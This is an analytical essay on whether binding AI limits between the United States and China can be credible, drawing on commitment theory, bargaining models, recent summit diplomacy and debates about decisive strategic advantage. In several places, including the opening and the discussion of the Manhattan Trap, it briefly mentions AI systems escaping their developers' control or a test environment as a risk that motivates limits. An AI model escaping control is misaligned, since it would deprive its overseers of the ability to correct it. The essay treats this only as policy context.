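# Whether binding limits on the United States and China can be made credible

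## What binding both powers would mean, and where the talks stand

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and people in both countries have proposed that the two governments limit it together. The proposals range from a hotline for reporting accidents to a ban on the most powerful systems. They are motivated by fears of AI-assisted terrorism and hacking, weapons that fire without a human decision, and systems that escape their developers' control. Any of these could harm both countries, whichever one caused it. But the two governments also compete over AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that this makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together.

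A second difficulty would remain even if both governments sincerely wanted a limit, because no court or police force has authority over them. If one side signs and then cheats, the other can complain, retaliate or cheat too, but it can't appeal to anyone able to make the cheater stop. So a limit holds only while each government believes that the other is keeping it and will continue to.

### Commitment, assurance and enforcement

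Suppose a family hires a builder to put in a kitchen, and he asks for the whole fee in advance. Once he has the money, a better-paid job elsewhere would give him a reason to leave the kitchen unfinished. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one will later have a reason to break it. Even if the builder is honest, the family can't tell, and his saying so doesn't help because a dishonest builder would say the same.

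A contractor can agree to take the last third of his fee only when the kitchen works. Walking away would then cost him money, so his promise becomes a credible commitment, meaning one that others believe because keeping it will still be in his interest when the time comes, or because he will be unable to break it. Self-binding is when a state deliberately gives up some of its future options in this way so that others can rely on it.

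Under the new arrangement, the family could invent faults and keep the last third. The builder therefore wants an assurance, which is a promise not to harm or exploit him if he does his part. Enforcement comes from a small-claims court, which can make either of them pay.

States have no court to enforce their commitments to each other, and Ukraine's experience shows what can follow. When the Soviet Union broke up, a large part of its nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders and refrain from force, and Ukraine gave up the warheads. The last of them was in Russia by mid-1996. Ukraine had bound itself very firmly, though Moscow had held the launch codes, so historians still argue over how much of a deterrent Ukraine surrendered. The assurances it received had no comparable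 backing, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The memorandum provided for consultations in case of a dispute and, for nuclear threats or attacks, an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

### Law, reversal and belief

People who call for a "binding" limit on AI may want any of three properties, and a rule can have one without the others.

A rule can be legally binding, meaning that the state has accepted an obligation under international law, normally by treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, was legally binding, but that did not make it hard to leave. The United States withdrew lawfully in 2002 after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required.

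The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was nearly the opposite. It was a political commitment, an agreement between governments that is not binding under international law, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. But under the deal Iran had removed the core of its reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete. That step was physically hard to reverse, and the American withdrawal did not undo it.

States sometimes also trust a rule that no law or physical constraint enforces. Through the 1960s, American and Soviet satellites photographed each other's territory, and neither side shot down the other's satellites, years before any treaty protected them. Each side wanted to keep taking pictures and could see that the other did too.

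Whether a limit on the United States or China works depends on whether the other government believes it will hold. Treaties and physical measures are ways to create that belief, but even an offer with many of them has to be judged by whether that government would rely on it.

### What the proposed limits ask

The mildest proposal is incident notification. Each government would warn the other when one of its AI systems did something dangerous, such as escaping from a test environment or attacking a foreign network. This would not restrict anyone's research, but a government would have to admit failures to its main rival, and perhaps reveal what its models can do, when it would least want to.

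A warning system also operates only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri makes this point in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, and concludes that the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system.

Rules on human control of weapons require more of the armed forces. A commander who must wait for a person's approval acts more slowly, and this disadvantage grows as the enemy's machines get faster. Compliance is also very hard to check from outside, because the difference between a drone that waits for permission and one that doesn't may be a software setting. The wording matters a good deal too, because an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds could arguably satisfy a rule that only requires a person to be "involved" in the decision.

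A capability threshold would attach duties, or a prohibition, to any model able to do some specified thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. This targets the danger directly, but someone has to test the model. A compute threshold instead relies on a proxy, the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the amount of calculation done on them. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and imposes extra duties on its developer. Chips and power stations are easier to count than abilities, but developers keep learning to get the same ability out of less calculation, so models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. For both powers to rely on any threshold, each would also have to open data centres or records to some form of checking, which neither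 has agreed to do.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast developers advance frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Some companies have tried it on their own. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman also eased off. In his announcement, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Pacing between governments would mean that the leader stops widening its lead and the follower stops closing the gap.

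The most far-reaching option is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that such systems can be built safely and strong public support for building them. A detailed draft treaty along these lines already exists. A ban would require both governments to give up, possibly permanently, what each may regard as the largest strategic prize available. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an American "super intelligence" dialogue is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the narrower sense used here.

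### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two governments started at the mild end of that range. Their officials met once in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk but published no result. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. It covered only that decision and came with no treaty or means of verification.

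After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China formally announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but Washington at first issued no parallel statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit presented a set of "historic deals" and adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting transactions and Beijing promoting a doctrine. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful, crediting the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

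The dialogue was still only a plan when Reuters first reported it in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest as a sign that Washington feared it was losing the race, and they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow.

In September things moved. A commerce ministry spokesman in Beijing said, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations in the United States. Xi's state visit to Washington followed, and at the end of it both governments published a few sentences on AI. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, reprinted them together:

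| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

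The American and Chinese texts from September match in substance, which could not be said in May, but they use different names for the technology. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while the Chinese text still says AI. The word itself matters little, but the difference suggests that the two governments could also disagree about what they agreed to do, and the September texts leave plenty of room for that. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) could find no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

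Some people on the Chinese side had noticed the gap. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that time had been very short in September and that the negotiators planned to discuss specifics in November. It listed three directions for the talks: a shared grading of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control; rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report; and including AI governance in a wider exchange where more countries could be heard. The second item is only a commentator's hope, but nothing else in the record comes close to enforcement.

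The third conflicts with American policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A month later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked for nearly the opposite when he called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

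The September outcome arguably deserves to be taken more seriously than its few sentences suggest. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that found no major breakthroughs, the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen pointed to the working-level contacts and a promised memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. He saw them as an effort to make stability outlast the leaders' personal warmth. He may be right, but the AI dialogue began within the trade talks, and a dispute over tariffs could easily end both.

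### What happened in November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated the incident channel, said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met on 19 November.

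It is unclear whether the dialogue met, but the evidence suggests it did not. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention a session of the dialogue. Neither does the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks the next day, when he listed the trip's achievements. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government had published a result.

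Bessent did announce an understanding on military AI, but he described it as two different rules, according to the Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would cover a drone picking a single target, while the second would apply only to the launch of a major operation. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes neither rule, only Xi's general call for human control. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

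The understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the only public evidence of its terms is one television interview with Bessent, who also said in it that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had again tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

### Which of these bind anyone

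None of them is legally binding. The Lima sentence and the September texts are political commitments, and the Shenzhen understanding has not appeared in any joint text. None is hard to reverse either. A government could abandon the dialogue by failing to propose a date, and it would have nothing to restore, because nobody has dismantled anything, handed it over or opened it to inspection.

The three measures differ more in credibility. The nuclear statement is probably credible, because neither leader has an obvious wish to let software start a nuclear war, but their restraint would be about as credible without it. The military understanding is less credible, because its scope is uncertain and breaking it could bring a real advantage in battle. The incident channel requires little, so both governments may well set it up and staff it. The difficulty will come when one of them has something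 embarrassing to report, because the other can't tell from silence whether nothing has happened or its rival has decided not to call.

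## Finding out why each side would break a limit

A government could have several reasons for not using an incident channel, so its silence is ambiguous. It could also have several reasons for breaking a larger promise, such as a cap on the size of AI training runs. If the two governments agree to such a cap and each suspects that the other will break it, they need to know why either would cheat before they add inspectors or penalties. Inspectors can expose a secret training run, but they can't do much about a government that has grown strong enough to break the cap openly.

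Four different causes could lead a government to break a limit. It may expect to gain from cheating before anyone notices. It may be willing to comply but doubt the other side's aims. It may foresee a power shift, which is a change in relative strength that leaves one state too strong for the current penalties to restrain. Or it may foresee a type shift, which is a change in a state's aims, for instance after an election or a succession, that makes the state's past conduct a poor guide to its future conduct. A rough way to tell these causes apart is to ask whether the government would comply if one of them were removed.

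| Cause | Question to ask | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen gain | Would it comply if it expected inspectors to catch it the same day? | Faster detection |
| Doubt about aims | Would it comply if it could read the other side's private papers? | Evidence of intentions that would be expensive to fake |
| Power shift | Would it comply if relative strength stayed where it is today? | A smaller shift, or no ability to exploit it |
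| Type shift | Would it comply if the other side's leaders and their aims never changed? | Commitments that outlast leaders |

The two governments may have different reasons to break a limit. Washington, which is ahead, might worry mainly that China would catch up in secret, while Beijing might worry about what a much stronger America would do. These reasons can affect whether a deal is necessary. *America First*, a newsletter essay, points out that the usual case for coordinating with China assumes that China might otherwise take the lead, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone.

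### Why rivals miss deals that both prefer

The theory behind these distinctions comes from the study of war. Wars are expensive, so two governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing reasons why rational leaders who count the costs might still fail to reach one.

One is private information, combined with a reason to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise with Russia, but most Russians badly underrated the Japanese military. Japan couldn't correct them by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia would have had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A government that wanted to prove what its best unreleased AI model can do would face a similar difficulty.

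More information doesn't always bring agreement, however. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) uses the example of Britain in 1939. British leaders had been unsure how much Hitler wanted. They grew more certain after he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and they learned that they would rather fight than satisfy him.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side is hiding anything. He describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Nor can they rely on the threat of later punishment, which sustains cooperation in many theories, because whoever is shot dead can't retaliate.

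Fearon doubts that this stark version explains many wars. He gives more weight to preventive war, in which a declining state fights before its rival becomes stronger. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wished to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to press anyway, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

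In his model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later rather than an invasion. Applied to AI, the model implies that expecting worse terms on trade or Taiwan would be enough to make Beijing distrust a limit that left America ahead, even if it didn't expect an American attack.

Powell showed that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states would save by not fighting. A state that is weak now but rising can try to satisfy its rival with concessions today, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then take by force.

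In the simplest version of Powell's model, if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and both governments are patient, they will fight when the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy half of what is at stake, no jump could be large enough. This is somewhat reassuring about nuclear war, but less so about a limit on AI, because breaking a limit would destroy far less than a war would. If the same arithmetic applies, and breaking the limit wasted only 2 per cent of what was at stake, a jump of just over 2 points would be enough. Powell did not study AI agreements, but he found the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and political fights over government agencies, so it isn't limited to war between states.

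The speed at which the balance of power changes also matters. Sometimes the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell shows that two states can get through a long series of such concessions without fighting if each one changes the balance only slightly. A sudden, large shift can lead to war. A limit on AI should therefore be easier to keep if capabilities grow steadily than if one breakthrough could change the balance in a few months.

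None of this makes it possible to predict when a deal will fail. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### How quickly someone has to notice

Suppose each government decides every quarter whether to keep the cap on training runs. While both comply, each gets a benefit *c* per quarter. A government that cheats gets a larger benefit, *t*, per quarter until the other side notices *k* quarters later. The agreement then collapses, and the cheater gets a smaller benefit, *p*, in every quarter after that. Each government values a benefit next quarter at *d* times the same benefit now, so if *d* is 0.9, a benefit three months away counts for 90 per cent as much.

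Complying forever is worth *c*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth [*t*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *pd*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*), which is *t* for *k* quarters and *p* from then on. Comparing the two, a government does at least as well by complying when

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*).

The numerator is what cheating adds each quarter, and the denominator is how much the cheater's payoff drops when the deal collapses. The left side shrinks with every quarter the cheating goes unnoticed.

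Let *c* be 3, *t* be 5, *p* be 1 and *d* be 0.9. The fraction is then 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, the limit holds as long as detection takes no more than six quarters, or a year and a half. That may be plenty of time if, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues, on-site inspectors could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. But a leader who faces an election soon may care less about the future. If *d* falls to 0.8, the limit holds only if detection takes no more than nine months.

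So far the cheater always ends up worse off. Now suppose that cheating might give it a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that rivals can no longer resist or retaliate effectively. This brings back the gunslingers' problem, because the losing side can't punish anyone. Let *q* be the chance of gaining this advantage and *w* = 10 be its value per quarter. The payoff after the collapse then changes from *p* to *qw* + (1 − *q*)*p*.

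With a 10 per cent chance of winning, that payoff rises from 1 to 1.9, and detection must come within four quarters to deter cheating. With a 20 per cent chance, it rises to 2.8, and even one quarter is too long. Once the chance passes about 22 per cent, the cheater expects more from the agreement's collapse than from the agreement itself, so even instant detection would not deter it.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. In the game, *q* stays the same however long the cheating lasts, though a longer head start should raise the chance of winning, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. The game includes the temptation to cheat but leaves out the fear that the other side will cheat first and the possibility that a race ends in disaster for both.

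It also treats each government as a single person with one set of interests. This can mislead because, as Powell shows, a faction in power may choose a fight its country would do better to avoid if winning would improve the faction's chance of staying in office. A president or a party leadership could break an AI limit for the same reason.

### When strength or aims change

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply these ideas to AI. They ask how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival if it alone had systems able to outperform people at most mental work. They want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking first.

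The power shift problem weakens both the evidence that a state will keep a limit and the penalties for breaking it. Washington's behaviour today, while other states can still constrain it, is a poor guide to how it would behave if they no longer could. An aggressive government also has every reason to imitate a restrained one until it has the advantage. A fine that looks enormous now might be trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might hardly need those dealings.

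This can happen even if a state's aims never change. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both states' aims are fixed and both sides know them.

The type shift problem is that aims change. An election can replace the leaders who made a promise, as happened before Trump withdrew from the Iran deal. China has no competitive national elections, but its leadership will also change through succession. Leaders who stay in power can change their aims too. Patell and Guest suggest that an adversary may expect American leaders to become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance.

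Under their formula, a rival will refrain from attacking only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the loss from fighting now divided by the loss it would suffer later. If the later loss would be five times as bad as a war today, the rival can tolerate a 20 per cent chance. The risk also accumulates, so if each election carried a 10 per cent chance of bringing in an aggressive government, the chance over three elections would be 27 per cent.

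### Would AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

In the quarterly game, a small change in the chance of a decisive advantage was enough to make a workable limit unworkable. Whether a limit can work therefore depends heavily on whether AI could provide such an advantage at all.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from people who think it could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months" would be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, if AI began to improve very rapidly. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They and others expect new kinds of weapons, and cyberattacks that might leave an enemy completely unable to retaliate.

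In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon himself doubts that even superintelligence would let a country overcome a nuclear power. He argues that the country would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of its enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other routes open, such as smuggling a bomb into a city.

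He points to North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make an invasion far too dangerous, and American wealth has not changed that. By the same logic, an AI-driven economic boom would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Fearon expects a threatened state to respond with decoys, better-hidden weapons and communications that hackers can't reach. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and AI might find weaknesses faster than that. Fearon accepts that delays could matter, especially in a conventional war. If China developed powerful AI first, for example, better targeting could help it disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

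Fearon has the stronger case on conquest, because the attacker has to be nearly certain of destroying all of the defender's weapons, while the defender needs only a few of them to survive. His argument does less to show that AI offers no prize worth cheating for, because a large but temporary lead could still be valuable.

Mistaken beliefs can also cause trouble. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. In the quarterly game, *q* is therefore the chance that a leader *believes* cheating would win.

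Doubt can therefore make a limit easier to keep. When the leader saw a 20 per cent chance of winning, even one quarter was too long for the inspectors to take. If he comes to think there is only a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, his chance of winning falls to 10 per cent and the inspectors have four quarters again. If he still sees a 20 per cent chance, but of a smaller lead worth 4 a quarter instead of 10, they have five quarters.

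Patell and Guest make a similar point about the fear of attack. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one aggressively. If the adversary gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, given that the ones before it were true, the combined danger would be 12.5 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent a rival could tolerate in the earlier example. The adversary may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case an American assurance only has to last until then.

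Sarah Kreps, however, argues in her chapter that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals have built, because it makes miscalculation more likely.

### Would a race defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and conclude that this is a reason not to race for it.

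Katzke and Futerman see three dangers. A rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. An AI able to defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control, and progress fast enough to leave every rival behind would allow little time to learn how to control the AI. If the builders did keep control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which Katzke and Futerman think liberal democracy might not survive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

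Katzke and Futerman say the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the quarterly game, a trust dilemma would mean that *t*, the gain from cheating, is smaller than *c*. If a collapse is worse still, the limit then holds however slow the inspectors are. Fearon says that two states facing only this kind of problem should be able to solve it by talking.

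Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race anyway. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

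Katzke and Futerman seem too optimistic in believing that checks on such an agreement could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing while the other holds back is worth 2, and racing together is worth 1. If holding back while the other races is worth 0, a government should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If being left behind in this way is worth −50, it needs to be about 86 per cent confident. The higher figure fits Katzke and Futerman's premises better, because they assume that the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

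*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises another difficulty. In a nuclear standoff, holding fire keeps both sides alive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more a leader must stand to gain before striking first. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the rival may go ahead anyway. Both the state that waits and the state that builds suffer the disaster, so its severity does not affect the choice between waiting and building. Warning leaders that the disaster would be worse than they think would therefore not change their decision. An agreement that stopped both sides would make waiting safer, but each would have to believe in it first.

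Leaders may also not accept that a race is self-defeating. An essay in Lawfare, an American legal and national-security publication, calls the race misguided but reports that its participants believe the winner will "rule the world". *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a forum post, describes a common hope among people worried about AI safety that Washington "wakes up" to the danger and a treaty with China becomes politically possible.

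Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and Bessent's insistence that American laboratories keep their lead suggest that Washington still thinks the race is worth winning. But a government that privately feared superintelligence might say the same things to get better terms. Beijing can't easily tell which is true, and Washington has the same problem interpreting Beijing's calls for global rules.

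## Deciding whether the stronger side should bind itself, and how equally

Washington could make its intentions easier to read by giving up some of the options that worry Beijing. For example, it might open its largest data centres to inspectors or pass a law that stops American developers at an agreed limit. Because the United States is ahead, it would be giving up freedom of action that China doesn't yet have. But there is an old argument that a strong party can gain by binding itself, and scholars have looked for evidence of it in the finances of English kings and in American policy after 1945.

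### What a strong state gains by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". He gave the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher achieves little, since any buyer would say so. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $16,001 would cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

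The trick fails if the seller pays the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, or if he has already made his own bet never to accept less than $19,000, in which case nobody buys the house. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled continually seeing this kind of commitment during five years of work on foreign aid and military talks under the Marshall Plan.

A government that wants a limit on AI needs to bind itself so that the other side can rely on its promise, whereas the house buyer binds himself to get a better price. Schelling's example is a company's legal "right" to be sued. Companies don't enjoy lawsuits, but nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they couldn't take it to court. Similarly, Washington has nothing to offer in return for Chinese restraint if it can't make a promise that Beijing believes.

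Kings who wanted to borrow money had this problem. In 1617 James I of England borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan, and they did not get their money back until 1628.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how this changed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary on new terms. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it. Parliament set aside specific taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. From 1694 the government also borrowed through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government had stopped paying it.

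Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national output to about 40 per cent. The government paid 14 per cent interest on its first large long-term loan in 1693, between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and 3 per cent in the 1730s. William had fewer powers than the kings before him, but he could pay for a war with France on a scale they could not have managed.

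A king who hopes to borrow again already has some reason to repay. North and Weingast point out that this reason is weakest in a major war, because a ruler who may lose his throne next year cares little about his credit in ten years. In the quarterly game described earlier, this is a fall in *d*, the weight a government gives to the future. The new institutions were useful because they still constrained the Crown when concern for its reputation did not.

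The financial evidence is weaker than it first looks. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability, and that Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European states that protected property less well. Britain's debt grew, but a government at war wants to borrow more anyway, so the growth doesn't show how far lenders trusted the new rules. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run. If lenders with their own money at stake took decades to be convinced, an act of Congress is unlikely to reassure Beijing within a year.

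Another difference is that Parliament forced the English Crown to accept its limits and had shown that it could remove a king. The wealthy people who lent to the Crown had representatives in Parliament, so they could protect their loans. Congress and the courts can restrain an American president, but they answer to Americans, and China has no representatives in Congress.

### Restraint between states

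Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks what a state does with the power it gains by winning a major war. It can dominate other states, withdraw, or try to build an order that they will accept. The United States chose the third option between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry argues that these institutions put some limits on America's use of its power, which made weaker states less afraid that it would dominate or abandon them. In return, America got arrangements that would serve it for a long time.

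In his phrase, such institutions "limit the returns to power", which means that whoever gets ahead can't take everything. The earlier example of a trust dilemma shows why that could matter for AI. With the same payoffs as before, and with *L* as the value of holding back while the other side races, a government should hold back when its confidence in the other's restraint is at least

(1 − *L*)/(9 − *L*).

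The earlier figure of 86 per cent came from setting *L* at −50. If American commitments made being left behind a serious but survivable loss for China rather than a catastrophe, with *L* at −10, Beijing would need to be only 58 per cent confident. But Beijing would also have to believe that those commitments would survive an American victory in the race, which is the power shift problem again.

Ikenberry expects this strategy to work best when the leader is far ahead and the states involved are democracies. The United States leads China in AI by much less than it led Europe in 1945, and China is not a democracy. He also notes that a weaker state may prefer to wait for better terms if it thinks the leader will decline. The closest parallel to China in his account is the Soviet Union's acceptance of a united Germany inside NATO. He thinks Soviet leaders accepted this more easily because Western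 institutions made the West less likely to exploit them. Those institutions may have helped, but the Soviet economy was failing and Moscow had few ways to refuse.

Realist political scientists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that institutions had much of this effect. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that institutions reflect the calculations of the great powers and have "no independent effect on state behavior", so a strong state obeys the rules only while they suit it. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply that governments put a great deal into institutions, which would be odd if institutions were useless.

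The Iraq War is a fair test, and Ikenberry himself discussed it in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019). In early 2003 the United States and Britain sought a further Security Council resolution to support an invasion. When it became clear they would not get one, they invaded anyway. As a realist would expect, the Council could not stop a president who had decided the matter was vital.

But acting without the Council may have been expensive. In the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, other countries covered about $54 billion of the United States' roughly $61 billion cost. In 2003 Washington paid for nearly everything itself. Some of that difference has nothing to do with the Council, since in 1991 Iraq had just seized Kuwait and rich neighbouring states were frightened. Even so, a higher bill is a much weaker restraint than a veto, and leaders who think AI will decide the balance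 of power would probably pay it.

In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange between Robert Jervis, Nau and Schweller, Jervis concedes that an institution won't restrain a major power at the moment of decision, but says it can affect which choices are available by then. He cites research finding that the British, German and American armed forces had neglected chemical weapons between the wars, which gave their leaders less reason to use them in the Second World War. For AI, this favours limits on things that take years to build, such as data centres, because a president who decides to break a limit can't order a training run in a data centre that hasn't been built.

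### Four tests of equal binding

Ikenberry observes that after 1945 the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible. Its allies accepted this, partly because they wanted American protection. China doesn't want that protection, so it is likely to examine closely whether a limit binds both sides equally. Four tests can help decide whether the stronger side should bind itself, and how equally.

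- *The same text.* Do the same words create the same duties for both states?
- *The same inspection.* Can inspectors see as much, as often and at as short notice in one country as in the other?
- *The same consequences.* Does a violation cost each violator about as much?
- *The same difficulty of exit.* Would leaving take each state as long and cost it as much?

Washington has twice accepted international inspection on terms that fail some of these tests.

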